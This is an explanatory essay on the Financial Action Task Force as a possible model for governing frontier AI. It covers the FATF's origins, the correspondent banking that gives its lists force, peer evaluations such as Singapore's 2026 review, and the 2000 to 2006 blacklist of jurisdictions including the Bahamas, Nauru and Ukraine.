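# The Financial Action Task Force as a model for governing AI: standards, peer review and grey-listing

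## What the FATF is and where it came from

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Paris-based intergovernmental body that sets the international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. No treaty created it, and it cannot fine a country or take one to court. Even so, more than 200 countries and territories have committed to put its 40 standards, the FATF Recommendations, into national law. According to the FATF's *Annual Report 2023-2024*, four in five of them now have the laws and institutions that the standards call for. This record interests people who work on AI governance because a body without a treaty might be able to spread safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in the same way. Whether it could depends on why countries complied with the FATF's standards, and a good part of the reason is the way banks move dollars.

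### Money laundering and soft law

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Suppose a dealer sells cocaine for $200,000 in cash. If he tries to buy a house with the cash, someone will ask where it came from. So he buys a pizzeria and pays the drug money into its bank account a few thousand dollars a week, as if diners had spent it. The pizzeria then pays "consulting fees" to a company abroad that he secretly owns, and the company buys him a house. Anyone who looks at the purchase sees a foreign firm with money in a respectable bank.

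The launderer needs a bank at two points, and the rules apply at both. The pizzeria's bank must know its customer, notice when a small restaurant takes in three times what a restaurant its size could earn, and report its suspicion to the country's financial intelligence unit, the agency that collects and analyses such reports. The foreign bank must find out who really owns the consulting company (the "beneficial owner"). The scheme works if either country lacks such a rule or doesn't enforce it, whatever the other country does. Governments had this problem in the 1980s. Some had laws against laundering but many had none, and investigators lost the trail when the money crossed a border.

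The FATF relies on soft law, meaning rules that are not legally binding but that states expect one another to follow. A state does not break international law merely by ignoring an FATF Recommendation, as it would by breaking a treaty it had ratified. Paragraph 48 of the FATF's *Mandate* (2019), the document under which the FATF now operates, states that the Mandate is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations".

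### How a dollar payment travels

Suppose an importer in Malawi owes a Turkish manufacturer $50,000 for water pumps. His bank in Lilongwe can easily take the money out of his account, but getting it to Turkey is harder because banks settle dollar debts with one another in the United States, largely through accounts at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Malawian bank has no account there, so it keeps a dollar account at a large bank in New York. This arrangement, in which one bank holds accounts for another, usually foreign, bank and makes payments on its behalf, is called correspondent banking.

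The Malawian bank sends an electronic message, normally over the SWIFT network that banks share, telling its New York correspondent to take $50,000 from that account and pay the manufacturer's bank. The Turkish bank keeps its own dollars at a second New York bank, so the first New York bank now has to pay the second. This step is called dollar clearing, and there are two main ways to do it. Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, moves each payment separately between the accounts that banks hold at the Federal Reserve. CHIPS, a private clearing house, offsets the payments that large banks owe one another, so that much less money has to move. The second New York bank then credits the Turkish bank, which credits the manufacturer. If both foreign banks use the same correspondent, it just changes two entries in its own books. In both cases the dollars stay within the American banking system,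 although the buyer and seller are thousands of miles from New York.

The New York bank has never met the importer, so it relies on the Malawian bank to have checked him and on Malawi's supervisors to have checked that bank. US law does not let it simply assume that either check was adequate. According to The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), US banks must assess the foreign bank's business, the account's purpose and expected activity, and the country's anti-money-laundering regime. A small bank in a poor country brings in modest fees, and a penalty from a US regulator can be very large, so a correspondent bank that comes to doubt Malawi's controls may well decide that the account is not worth keeping.

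If the correspondent bank closes the account, the Malawian bank has to find another correspondent or pay a third bank to pass its payments along. If it can do neither, its customers lose their ordinary means of paying in dollars. The FATF's public lists of countries with weak controls get much of their force from such private decisions, which no government has to order.

### From drug money to an open-ended mandate

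The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989. They were concerned about the cocaine and heroin trade. The United Nations had put worldwide drug proceeds at $300 billion in 1987, and traffickers were moving the money through ordinary banks. According to an anniversary history, the FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the original assignment was to study how criminals launder money, review what governments had done about it, and set out what else they should do.

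The FATF started with 16 members. The seven summit countries and the European Commission brought in Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, partly for their expertise. Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland all protected bank secrecy at the time, so some of the countries most likely to object were already members when the drafting began.

France held the first presidency. According to the FATF's *Annual Report 1990* (1990), three working groups dealt respectively with statistics and methods, legal questions, and administrative and financial cooperation. *35 years of 40 Recommendations* (Karataev, 2025) dates the adoption of the first 40 Recommendations to April 1990, nine months after the summit. The Recommendations covered national criminal law, the duties of banks, and cooperation between countries.

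In 1996 the FATF extended its rules beyond drug money and required banks to report suspicious transactions. In October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, it issued eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing, and it later added a ninth. People in the field then began to use the term AML/CFT, short for anti-money-laundering and countering the financing of terrorism. In 2012 the FATF merged the special recommendations into a single set of 40 and, with Iran and North Korea in mind, added rules on proliferation financing, the funding of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. In 2018 it extended the rules to virtual assets such as bitcoin.

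None of these changes had to be signed or ratified. The FATF amended 10 of its 40 Recommendations between 2012 and 2019, and revised seven between 2022 and 2024. A treaty with 200 parties would be very hard to amend at that rate. Being able to update standards this quickly is one of the model's more attractive features for governing AI, which changes from month to month.

For its first thirty years the FATF worked under fixed-term mandates that its members had to renew. On 12 April 2019 ministers meeting in Washington made the mandate open-ended because, according to the FATF's announcement (2019), they saw money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing as lasting threats that need a sustained political commitment. They also agreed to meet every two years from 2022. The document they adopted disclaims any legal effect.

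### Members, plenary, secretariat

The FATF has 40 members: 38 countries and territories, including Russia, whose membership is suspended, and two organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Indonesia was the most recent to join, in 2023, and the last G20 country to do so. Together the members account for about 90% of the world's economic output. Each member government commits to implement the Recommendations in full and to undergo mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries review it and the FATF publishes their review.

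The plenary, the meeting of all members, adopts standards, admits members, approves the budget and decides which countries to list. It normally meets in February, June and October. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that over three days in October 2026 delegates took those four jurisdictions off the grey list, adopted evaluations of Mexico and the United States, approved a report on scam compounds and agreed to speed up a review of virtual-asset rules. In 2019, around 700 officials attended a typical round of meetings and had some 180 papers to get through in a week.

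The plenary decides by consensus. It has neither the weighted voting of the International Monetary Fund nor the formal vetoes that a few great powers hold on the UN Security Council. In practice, a proposal passes when no member is determined enough to block it. Iceland therefore formally has the same standing as the United States or China, and every major financial centre already backs a new standard by the time it is published.

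A president from one of the member governments chairs the meetings and speaks for the body. The 2019 mandate extended the term from one year to two, and it cannot be renewed. Each president chooses priorities, subject to the plenary's approval. Giles Thomson of the United Kingdom, who took over on 1 July 2026, has fraud as his main theme (FATF, 2026). T. Raja Kumar of Singapore, the president before last, prioritised the recovery of criminal assets. A steering group advises the president between meetings.

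The FATF has a small permanent staff. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich economies, provides its secretariat in Paris, although the FATF is a separate body. The secretariat began with three people and had 50 by 2019. In 2023, *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year*, from the trade outlet AML Intelligence, put the number at 71, including staff on loan from governments. The budget has since reached 15 million euros. Members fund it, each paying an equal base fee plus an amount based on the OECD's scale of contributions.

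That is very little for a body with worldwide reach, but the figure somewhat understates the full cost, because national officials do much of the work on their own governments' payrolls. They draft the papers, sit on the working groups and travel as evaluators. An AI body modelled on the FATF would need a comparable supply of experts in national ministries and agencies, and their cost would not appear in its budget either.

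### The regional bodies

Malawi belongs to the Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group, one of nine regional bodies that apply the FATF's standards and reviews to countries that are not FATF members. Governments have set up these bodies since 1993 in the Caribbean, Latin America, West Africa, Central Africa, the Middle East and elsewhere. The FATF has only 40 members, but through the regional bodies it came to cover more than 200 jurisdictions. Each body endorses the Recommendations, reviews its own members and publishes the results. At first the bodies used their own methods, but by 2004 all those then in existence had agreed to use the FATF's. They also arrange training and technical help, which the poorer members need.

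Regional bodies are associate members, and their delegates attend the plenary and contribute to its working groups. But only the plenary adopts standards, and under the mandate it consists of full members. Malawi must therefore meet rules it had no part in deciding, which has long been a source of complaint.

The FATF has recently made some concessions, such as inviting individual countries from the regional bodies as guests. The FATF (2025) announced that Nigeria and Jamaica would join Kenya in that role in October 2025. Barbados, Namibia and Thailand were due to attend for the first time a year later, according to The Tribune's *First FATF plenary under UK Presidency to take place from October 28-30*. In February 2026 the plenary also agreed on measures to give the regional bodies more of a say, though the FATF (2026) did not specify them in its summary.

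### From Recommendation to statute

After the FATF plenary adopts a Recommendation, each government drafts a bill or regulation that suits its own legal system, and its parliament or regulator passes it. The duty is then part of domestic law. A bank in Lilongwe that fails to identify its customer breaks Malawian law, and a Malawian authority can punish it. The same holds in rich countries. According to The National Law Review, American banks' obligations come from US law, and an FATF listing only informs their assessment of risk.

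The first step in spreading the FATF's standards beyond its plenary is voluntary. An early edition of *The Forty Recommendations*, from when the FATF had 29 member countries, distinguishes between members, which have agreed to implement the measures, and all other countries, which the FATF encourages to adopt them. Encouragement alone is unlikely to have produced laws in some 200 jurisdictions. A later FATF history, *20 years*, attributes the further pressure mainly to peer review, in which a government has to explain to its peers, and then in public, why it has no such law. Since 2000, when the FATF published its first blacklist, a government that does badly in its review has also had to consider how banks in New York will respond.

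The FATF reports that many countries have passed new laws after its decisions. In 2015 it examined whether nearly 200 jurisdictions had made terrorist financing a crime and could freeze terrorists' assets, and it says 96 countries then passed laws to close the gaps. It also credits its tighter standard on foreign terrorist fighters with new legislation in at least 47 countries. That second figure is harder to credit to the FATF alone, because in 2014 a binding UN Security Council resolution had already required all states to criminalise the financing of such fighters' travel. Many of those governments therefore had a legal duty to act as well as an FATF standard to meet.

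It is similarly hard to tell how much the FATF changed its members' laws in its early years. By 1993 nearly all members had made it a crime to launder drug money, and the FATF attributes this to its standards and peer reviews. But a 1988 UN convention required its parties to do the same thing. National laws also sometimes came before the standard. In 1994, 19 members already required their banks to report suspicious transactions, two years before the FATF made this mandatory. In that case the FATF turned what most members were already doing into an expectation for everyone else.

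The UN Security Council has also made an existing FATF standard binding on all states. In March 2019, Resolution 2462 required them to criminalise terrorist financing even where nobody can link the money to a particular attack. The FATF describes this as the first of its standards that the Council wrote into international law. The resolution urges, but does not require, states to implement the rest of the Recommendations.

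The FATF has no treaty of its own, but treaties and Security Council resolutions have supported its criminal-law standards for almost all of its history. Its preventive rules, on how a bank checks a customer, who counts as a beneficial owner and what a supervisor must inspect, have had much less of this support. Later UN conventions mention customer identification and the reporting of suspicious transactions in general terms and leave most of the detail to others. The preventive rules are the closer parallel to safety duties on AI developers, and their spread is better evidence of what soft law can do by itself.

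## How countries are examined and rated

A mutual evaluation ends in a set of published grades. Bad grades can put a country on a public list, so whether pressure falls on the right governments depends on how accurate the grades are.

The FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) shows how the process works now. Singapore is a useful case because it is a rich financial centre with capable police and regulators, so any shortcomings in its system are unlikely to be due to poverty or incompetence.

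### From questionnaire to follow-up

The country under review first fills in a detailed questionnaire about its laws, regulations and agencies, as Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014) describe in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*. They studied the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which carries out some of these evaluations alongside the FATF and the regional bodies. Since 2013 the country has also had to assess how well its own system works.

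The six assessors who evaluated Singapore came from Australia's home affairs department, China's central bank, India's revenue department, Indonesia's financial intelligence unit, New Zealand's justice ministry and the UK Treasury. Five staff supported them, three from the FATF secretariat and two from the Asia/Pacific Group, the regional body that ran the evaluation jointly with the FATF.

The team begins with a desk review, comparing the country's statutes, regulations and case law with the Recommendations. In the current round, it skips any Recommendation where neither the country's rules nor the FATF's standard has changed since the last evaluation, and keeps the old grade.

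The team then visits the country. Its visit to Singapore ran from 1 to 18 July 2025, which is about the usual length. Assessors meet officials, banks and other private firms, and at the end they discuss their initial conclusions with the government. The report describes the country as it stood on the last day of the visit, so a law passed a week later does not count.

The assessors and the government exchange drafts for months while the government contests wording and grades. Three outside reviewers, from the World Bank, Finland's finance ministry and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, also read Singapore's report. In February 2026 it went to the FATF plenary, which decides on the text and the grades. For a country outside the FATF, the regional body's plenary does this. Singapore's report was published on 6 May, ten months after the visit.

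A country's grades determine which of three tracks it enters next. Mothership (2026), a Singaporean news site, lists them from best to worst as regular follow-up, enhanced follow-up, and a process under the FATF's International Co-operation Review Group that can end in public listing. Singapore was put in enhanced follow-up after its 2016 evaluation and has now moved up to regular follow-up. It also received a "roadmap" of 12 actions, three for each of the four areas where its results were weakest. Under the current procedures, countries that do not fix their key deficiencies within three years may face listing, according to the trade site AMLP Forum. The last steps for FATF members that still fail to improve are a public statement and then a discussion of whether to suspend their membership, according to the anti-corruption research centre U4 (2015).

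### The two scales

The older scale measures technical compliance, meaning whether the required laws, rules and powers exist. Assessors break each of the 40 Recommendations into criteria, check them one by one, and give one of four grades:

- *Compliant*: no shortcomings.
- *Largely compliant*: minor shortcomings.
- *Partially compliant*: moderate shortcomings.
- *Non-compliant*: major shortcomings.

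The newer scale measures effectiveness, meaning whether the system gets the results it exists to produce. The FATF has defined 11 such results, the Immediate Outcomes, and these also have four grades:

- *High*: the country achieves the outcome to a very large extent and needs only minor improvements.
- *Substantial*: it achieves the outcome to a large extent and needs moderate improvements.
- *Moderate*: it achieves the outcome to some extent and needs major improvements.
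- *Low*: it achieves the outcome barely or not at all and needs fundamental improvements.

"Moderate" is therefore a worse grade than it sounds.

The table shows Singapore's 2026 grades on both scales. The right-hand column covers the Recommendations that the assessors matched to each outcome. Five other Recommendations, on matters such as statistics and police powers, apply to several outcomes.

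| Immediate Outcome | Effectiveness | Matching Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment, policy and coordination | Substantial | 1 compliant, 1 largely |
| 2. International cooperation | Substantial | 4 compliant, 1 largely |
| 3. Banks, other financial firms and virtual assets | Substantial | 12 compliant, 3 largely |
| 4. Non-financial businesses | Substantial | 1 compliant, 2 largely |
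| 5. Ownership of companies and trusts | Moderate | 2 partially |
| 6. Financial intelligence | Substantial | 1 largely |
| 7. Laundering investigations and prosecutions | Moderate | 1 compliant |
| 8. Recovery of criminal assets | Substantial | 2 largely |
| 9. Terrorist-financing investigations and prosecutions | Substantial | 1 largely |
| 10. Terrorist-financing prevention and sanctions | Moderate | 1 compliant, 1 largely |
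| 11. Proliferation-financing sanctions | Moderate | 1 largely |

FATF's *Singapore*, the country's page on the FATF website, lists the country as compliant with 24 of the 40 Recommendations, largely compliant with 14 and partially compliant with two. No outcome was rated "high". Of the four areas with a "moderate" rating, only company and trust ownership also had weak laws. The laws in the other three were good or perfect.

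### Why the FATF began to grade results

Until 2013 the assessors had only something like the first scale. In the 2003 to 2012 round of evaluations, they checked whether a country had made laundering a crime and set up a financial intelligence unit, whether banks were sending it reports, and whether anyone was being convicted. Halliday and colleagues describe how Mauritius was rated only "partially compliant" for its supervision in 2008 because of technical points, such as regulations that were not explicit enough about money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses. The method did not require assessors to find out whether criminals were laundering much money through those businesses.

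A country could also pass this kind of inspection by copying the required laws and not using them. The assessors would have recorded progress even though little had changed for launderers. By the end of the round, officials at the FATF, the IMF and the World Bank admitted that they did not know how effective the systems were, or exactly what the systems were supposed to achieve. According to Halliday and colleagues, no serious research had shown that countries with better grades had less money laundering.

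The FATF responded with its 2013 *Methodology*, the assessors' manual. It set a single top-level objective, to protect the financial system and the wider economy from dirty money. Below that objective are three intermediate outcomes, followed by the 11 Immediate Outcomes, which are the level that assessors grade. The *Methodology* also acknowledged that a country might have weak laws and good results, or the reverse.

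### Singapore's laundering offence

Recommendation 3 requires countries to make money laundering a crime, and under Immediate Outcome 7 assessors judge whether countries investigate and punish it. The assessors found that Singapore met all the criteria for Recommendation 3 and rated it compliant. Its statute covers the proceeds of more than 600 serious offences, including offences committed abroad. Prosecutors do not have to convict anyone of the original crime first. An individual can get ten years in prison and a fine of about $370,000, and companies face larger fines.

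The assessors graded Singapore only moderate on results. Between 2020 and 2024, Singapore's police and other agencies opened 11,189 laundering investigations. Victims' complaints, mostly about online fraud, prompted 82% of these, while financial intelligence prompted only 2%. The typical suspect was a "money mule", someone who lets a gang use their bank account. In one case, two swindlers abroad got three Singaporean women to open accounts for money taken from victims of love scams.

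Singapore's own risk assessment had stressed the threat from foreign criminals who pass their money through its banks and companies, yet 93% of the investigations concerned domestic crimes. Only about 100 involved corruption and 34 involved tax crime. The agencies sent 7,594 cases to the prosecutors, who charged 682 people. Only 12 of those charged were professional intermediaries such as lawyers and company-formation agents. The number of investigations had roughly quadrupled since the previous evaluation, while the prosecutors had gained one post.

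The assessors' findings on Singapore's law and on its results differed most over penalties. They accepted that the maximum sentences were "proportionate and dissuasive", but concluded that the sentences courts imposed were proportionate but did not dissuade. Of those sent to prison, 72% got less than a year. In 2023 the police broke up a scheme that had brought some 3 billion Singapore dollars in foreign gambling proceeds into the country, one of the largest laundering cases anywhere. Ten people were convicted, mostly after plea deals, and got 13 to 17 months each.

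Some of the gap between law and results comes from timing. In 2024 Singapore changed its statute so that prosecutors no longer have to prove that the money came from a crime abroad, which is hard when the evidence is in another country. The change helped Singapore meet the criteria at once, but no prosecutor had used it by the time of the visit. A government can amend a law in months, while a financial-crime case can take years, so technical grades will usually improve first.

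### The gap across the network

The *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (FATF, 2022) compared laws with results across the world. The FATF judged that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2022). Both that figure and the FATF's more recent one, four in five countries, describe laws and institutions rather than success against crime.

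Results lagged, with many countries struggling to prosecute big cross-border cases and to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous shell companies and trusts. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, businesses outside finance often did not understand their risks. Another law firm, also writing on JD Supra, interpreted the report to mean that the 120 countries assessed had largely treated the new rules as boxes to tick.

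In the *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (April 2022), ministers from the FATF's members noted "with concern" that not all countries had achieved effectiveness. They also pledged to repair their own "significant technical compliance deficiencies", which means the members that write the standards had not fully put them into law themselves.

In 2019 the FATF began a strategic review of how it runs evaluations, and it put the conclusions into practice in the fifth round, which began in 2024. AML Intelligence lists the main changes. The FATF now evaluates countries every six years instead of about every ten. Assessors give more weight to effectiveness and to each country's main risks, and they grade the financial sector separately from other businesses, such as estate agents and casinos. Previously, a shared grade could hide those businesses' poorer results. Assessors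 now also set deadlines for carrying out their recommendations.

The shorter cycle may matter most. Singapore's two latest reports are ten years apart, so for much of that time a bank consulting Singapore's grades would have seen ratings of an earlier system. Follow-up reports filled part of the gap, but the one from 2019 dealt with technical compliance. However, the FATF calls an evaluation "complex and time-consuming" in its handout on the new procedures, and a six-year cycle will need many more assessors each year than a ten-year one.

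### How assessors reach a grade

An effectiveness grade is useful only if a different team assessing the same country would probably have given the same one. Halliday and colleagues doubted that it would. They had carried out more than 65 interviews in the IMF's legal department, spoken to senior FATF staff, and closely studied the IMF's evaluations of Armenia, Germany, Mauritius and the Netherlands. Those evaluations all predate the effectiveness grades, so the study's evidence concerns the old method, and its claims about the new one are predictions. Twelve years later, the Singapore report makes it possible to check some of them.

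One worry was that the outcomes were too vague to measure. According to the 2013 manual, an effective system "makes the country an unattractive location for criminals" and "dissuades potential criminals". Nobody had specified how to measure attractiveness to criminals, or how much of it was acceptable. Halliday and colleagues predicted that assessors who could not observe such results would count activity instead.

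Singapore's grade for Outcome 7 is based mainly on the numbers of investigations, prosecutions and sentences. The assessors compared these with the country's risks and concluded that the two matched "to some extent", the wording used for a "moderate" rating. This method is an improvement on checking statutes, because it exposed a mismatch between Singapore's caseload and its main risks that reading the law could not have revealed. But it does not measure how much money criminals launder there, or whether the amount is rising.

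The counts can mislead. Halliday and colleagues note that banks in some countries report a suspicious transaction on the slightest doubt, while banks in others look into it first. A high total may therefore reflect only a low threshold. Singapore's count of 11,189 investigations has the same flaw. Its law requires the police to open an investigation whenever they have reason to suspect a serious offence, however small the sum, and they open a separate laundering case for every online-fraud complaint. The assessors treated the small share of investigations that reached court as a weakness, though they acknowledged that this practice inflated the total. A country whose police ignored minor complaints would have had a higher share without necessarily having a better system.

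Most countries can offer much less data than Singapore. When the IMF asked 48 of its members, many of them rich, what data they held, only 21% had an estimate of the total proceeds of crime and 31% could give the number of suspected laundering cases. Even Singapore's figures do not always agree. The assessors credit it with an 82% conviction rate, but their table shows 479 people convicted out of 682 prosecuted, or 70%. Cases still before the courts may explain the difference, though the report does not show how the assessors reached the higher figure.

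Assessors also depend on the government under review for much of what they see. In the evaluations that Halliday and colleagues studied, officials largely chose which private firms the team would meet. Almost all of the Singapore financial regulator's work is routine checks on firms' controls, and Singapore keeps no complete statistics on what these checks cover or find. The assessors graded its financial supervision "substantial" after accepting case studies from the authorities as proof that the checks were rigorous. The checks may well have been rigorous, but case studies are weak proof of this because governments choose ones that make them look good.

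The complaint about inconsistent grades is harder to judge. Halliday and colleagues observe that very corrupt countries with huge flows of dirty money had received grades on core Recommendations similar to those of much cleaner ones. This was not necessarily a mistake on the old scale, since two countries can have equally good statutes. But it does show that a bank could learn little from those grades about the risk of dealing with either country. The effectiveness grades are supposed to separate such countries, but the study came too early to test whether they do so reliably.

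Its evidence about the assessors is more worrying, because the new scale requires more judgment than the old one. Many assessors did only one evaluation. The researchers heard informally that 80% did, though this is hearsay. IMF staff and national officials also complained that one-time assessors did less than their share and produced uneven work. Peer review makes it hard to avoid using one-time assessors, because officials with jobs at home cannot spend their careers inspecting other countries. Some assessors also said that plenaries had set aside their professional judgments for political reasons.

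The FATF's answer to the study is mostly in its revised manuals, but two World Bank officials replied directly. In the World Bank's *Assessing the Assessors*, Jean Pesme and Emile van der Does de Willebois accepted that evaluations, including the Bank's own, had concentrated on written rules. They objected that the study gave too little credit to the reforms of 2012 and 2013, under which a country's efforts should match its risks. A poor country that runs on cash need not spend much on policing its stock market, they argued, while a sophisticated financial centre that sells companies to foreigners should watch its company register closely. They also pointed to better training for assessors and earlier quality checks on drafts.

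The Singapore report supports part of this defence. Singapore is such a centre, and its assessors rated it moderate on company ownership partly because hardly anyone verifies the information companies give the register. The original critics were not persuaded, however. *Anti-money laundering*, a critique of the whole regime, quotes a 2018 article in which Levi, Reuter and Halliday looked at the new effectiveness grades and found little resemblance to what social scientists call an evaluation, which is a test of how well a policy achieves its goals.

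Some of the outcomes can be tested more directly. The political scientist Jason Sharman asked firms in many countries, including rich ones, to set up anonymous shell companies for him, which the FATF's standards forbid. Halliday and colleagues proposed that assessors run similar tests, such as trying to open a bank account without the required documents. Pesme and van der Does de Willebois agreed that such methods would be very useful, but warned that they might cost too much and take too long.

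## The first blacklist, 2000 to 2006

A mutual evaluation requires the government's consent, and in the late 1990s many governments had not given it. In February 2000 the FATF published 25 criteria for identifying "Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories". It applied them to 47 jurisdictions outside its membership and put 23 on a public blacklist. By October 2006 it had removed them all.

### The criteria and the reviews

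The criteria fell into four groups. The largest covered loopholes in financial regulation, such as anonymous accounts and secrecy laws that kept bank records from supervisors. Another covered company law that let owners stay hidden. A third covered obstacles to international cooperation, such as refusing to answer foreign investigators. The last covered a lack of staff and money, so the FATF could label a government "non-cooperative" partly because it was too poor to run a financial intelligence unit.

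FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative* describes how jurisdictions were reviewed. Review groups collected a jurisdiction's laws, compared them with the criteria and sent the jurisdiction a draft report. The jurisdiction commented in writing and then in face-to-face meetings before the FATF plenary adopted the report.

The process somewhat resembled peer review, except that the jurisdiction had not asked for the examination and had no seat in the plenary that decided the result. Some of the governments had accepted the FATF's standards in another setting. The Bahamas, for example, belonged to the Caribbean regional body, which had endorsed the 40 Recommendations. But the Bahamas had not agreed to the 25 criteria, or to a list of places that foreign banks should be wary of.

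The FATF treated its own members differently. Austria still allowed anonymous savings passbooks, which paid out to whoever held the book and knew the password. In February 2000, the same month it published the criteria, the FATF threatened to suspend Austria's membership unless it abolished them, and Austria gave in. Austria faced this pressure as a member that had accepted the rules and helped to write them.

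### From 15 names to 23

The FATF published its first blacklist, of 15 jurisdictions, on 22 June 2000. Several were small islands with large offshore banking sectors, but the list also included Russia, Israel and the Philippines. The US Treasury secretary, Lawrence Summers, welcomed it as a "landmark step" against safe havens for criminals' money (*Statement by Treasury Secretary Lawrence H. Summers*, 2000).

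On 8 July the G-7 Finance Ministers (2000) announced that they and other FATF members were sending advisories to their banks, calling for "enhanced scrutiny" of transactions involving the 15 listed jurisdictions. Without such advisories, the list would have had little force. By then the FATF had published reviews of 29 jurisdictions and failed just over half of them. Jersey, Malta and Mauritius were among those that passed.

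By 5 October, 15 weeks after the announcement, seven of the 15 jurisdictions had already passed new laws, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Not so non-co-operative now*. The FATF's president, José María Roldán, nevertheless called it "premature" to take any of them off the list. In a progress report the following February, the FATF (2001) accepted that seven jurisdictions had enacted most or all of the legislation they needed, but it also wanted to see how they were applying it. It would consider their institutions, the reports banks filed, the inspections supervisors carried out and the laundering cases investigators opened.

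The first four names came off in June 2001. The FATF added six others in the same month and two more in September.

| Removed | Listed in June 2000 | Listed in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | Bahamas, Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein, Panama | |
| June 2002 | Israel, Lebanon, St Kitts and Nevis | Hungary |
| October 2002 | Dominica, Marshall Islands, Niue, Russia | |
| February 2003 | | Grenada |
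| June 2003 | St Vincent and the Grenadines | |
| February 2004 | | Egypt, Ukraine |
| July 2004 | | Guatemala |
| February 2005 | Cook Islands, Philippines | Indonesia |
| October 2005 | Nauru | |
| June 2006 | | Nigeria |
| October 2006 | | Myanmar |

The FATF could ask its members to apply countermeasures against jurisdictions that did too little. Banks would have to identify customers from the listed country more strictly and treat transactions involving it as more likely to be suspicious. Supervisors would be more cautious about letting its banks open branches abroad. The February 2000 criteria report also raised the possibility of restricting or banning transactions. The FATF threatened several governments with countermeasures and called for them against three: Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar.

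### The Bahamas

The Bahamas already had a law against money laundering when the FATF listed it. The reviewers objected mainly to its offshore companies, which could issue bearer shares. These shares belong to whoever physically holds the certificate, so no register could show who owned the company. Some professional intermediaries could also refuse to identify their clients, and foreign courts waited a long time for answers to their requests.

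The Bahamian parliament passed laws before the end of 2000 that abolished bearer shares, created a financial intelligence unit and tightened the rules on identifying customers. The FATF also credited the Bahamas with a statute on evidence for proceedings in other jurisdictions, which addressed the complaint about foreign courts. The country came off the list in June 2001, a year after going on it.

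The Bahamas had a strong reason to reform quickly. Finance was its largest industry after tourism and depended on foreign banks, whose home governments had just told them to be careful. Most of the industry could also survive the reforms, because a bank in Nassau could still make money from customers it had identified.

### Nauru

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, had mined most of its phosphate and was looking for other income. It sold licences to some 400 shell banks, which had no office or staff on the island and often none anywhere else. The island became notorious after a Russian central bank official estimated that $70 billion had left Russia through its banks in 1998, though nobody could check the figure.

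The FATF listed Nauru in June 2000 and a year later gave it until 30 September 2001 to pass adequate legislation. Nauru passed an anti-money-laundering act in August. The FATF found the act deficient, extended the deadline to the end of November, and called for countermeasures in December.

The countermeasures worked slowly. The shell banks kept their licences until 2003, when Nauru's parliament moved to abolish them. The FATF withdrew the countermeasures in October 2004 and removed Nauru from the list a year later. The process took more than five years, even though Nauru is one of the smallest states in the world.

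Ukraine gave way much sooner. The FATF listed it in September 2001, judged its first anti-money-laundering law inadequate, and called for countermeasures on 20 December 2002. Parliament amended the law within weeks, and the FATF withdrew the countermeasures on 14 February 2003. Ukraine stayed on the list for another year while the FATF watched how it applied the new rules.

The difference probably lies in what each government stood to lose by complying. Ukraine's exporters and ordinary banks needed correspondent banks abroad, and better controls would help keep those relationships. Nauru was making money from its lack of controls. The reform the FATF wanted would end that business, so a threat to cut it off gave the government little reason to close it voluntarily.

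American law also makes it hard to tell how much the FATF's countermeasures achieved on their own. In October 2001 the US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which forbade American banks to hold accounts for foreign shell banks. In December 2002, on the day the FATF called for countermeasures against Ukraine, the US Treasury used another part of the act to designate Nauru and Ukraine as "primary money laundering concerns", which allowed it to restrict their access to American banks.

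### Why the FATF stopped adding names

The FATF reviewed no new jurisdictions for the blacklist after 2001. It still had work to do, because 11 of the 23 jurisdictions it had listed were still on the blacklist at the end of 2002.

The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank played a large part in the decision. After the attacks of September 2001, the FATF's members wanted both institutions to assess countries' controls on money laundering as part of their regular examinations of financial systems. Both had the professional staff and almost worldwide membership that the FATF lacked. But their assessments were voluntary and held every country to the same standard. Their executive boards, which also represented the countries the FATF targeted, did not want to be associated with a process that a club of mostly rich countries imposed on outsiders.

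In 2002 the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank agreed to a 12-month trial of assessments, on the condition that the FATF did not start another blacklisting round during the trial. The FATF accepted, and the Fund and the Bank made the assessments permanent in 2004. In May 2004 ministers adopted a new mandate for the FATF. It called for stronger cooperation with both institutions, a larger membership and better relations with non-member countries (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

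The political scientist Rainer Hülsse concludes from this, in *Even clubs can't do without legitimacy* (2008), that a club imposing rules on outsiders needs legitimacy to be fully effective, meaning that those under the rules must accept its right to make them. The conventional view is that such a club has to choose between the two, because it can coerce outsiders and get results or consult them and get less. Hülsse accepts that the blacklist greatly improved compliance. But he argues that the FATF withdrew it because so many people called it illegitimate, and that the FATF had practical reasons to listen. A government that thinks a rule illegitimate may pass the law and then do nothing with it, so the FATF needed governments to accept the rules to get actual as well as formal compliance.

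*Transnational regulatory networks*, a paper on the FATF's rules against terrorist financing, takes a similar position. It finds that the FATF has secured formal compliance but warns that this does not guarantee real compliance or enforcement. It considers the FATF's later efforts to build legitimacy insufficient.

### Did coercion work?

The opposing view is that the campaign worked because it was coercive. The FATF had been publishing its Recommendations for ten years when it drew up the list, so the targets had had plenty of time to adopt them voluntarily. Once listed, seven passed legislation within 15 weeks. Ukraine's first law was only a few weeks old when countermeasures made the country pass a better one. The Philippine president signed the country's first anti-money-laundering act on 29 September 2001, one day before the FATF's deadline for countermeasures. It is very hard to attribute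 that timing to a sudden belief that the rules were legitimate.

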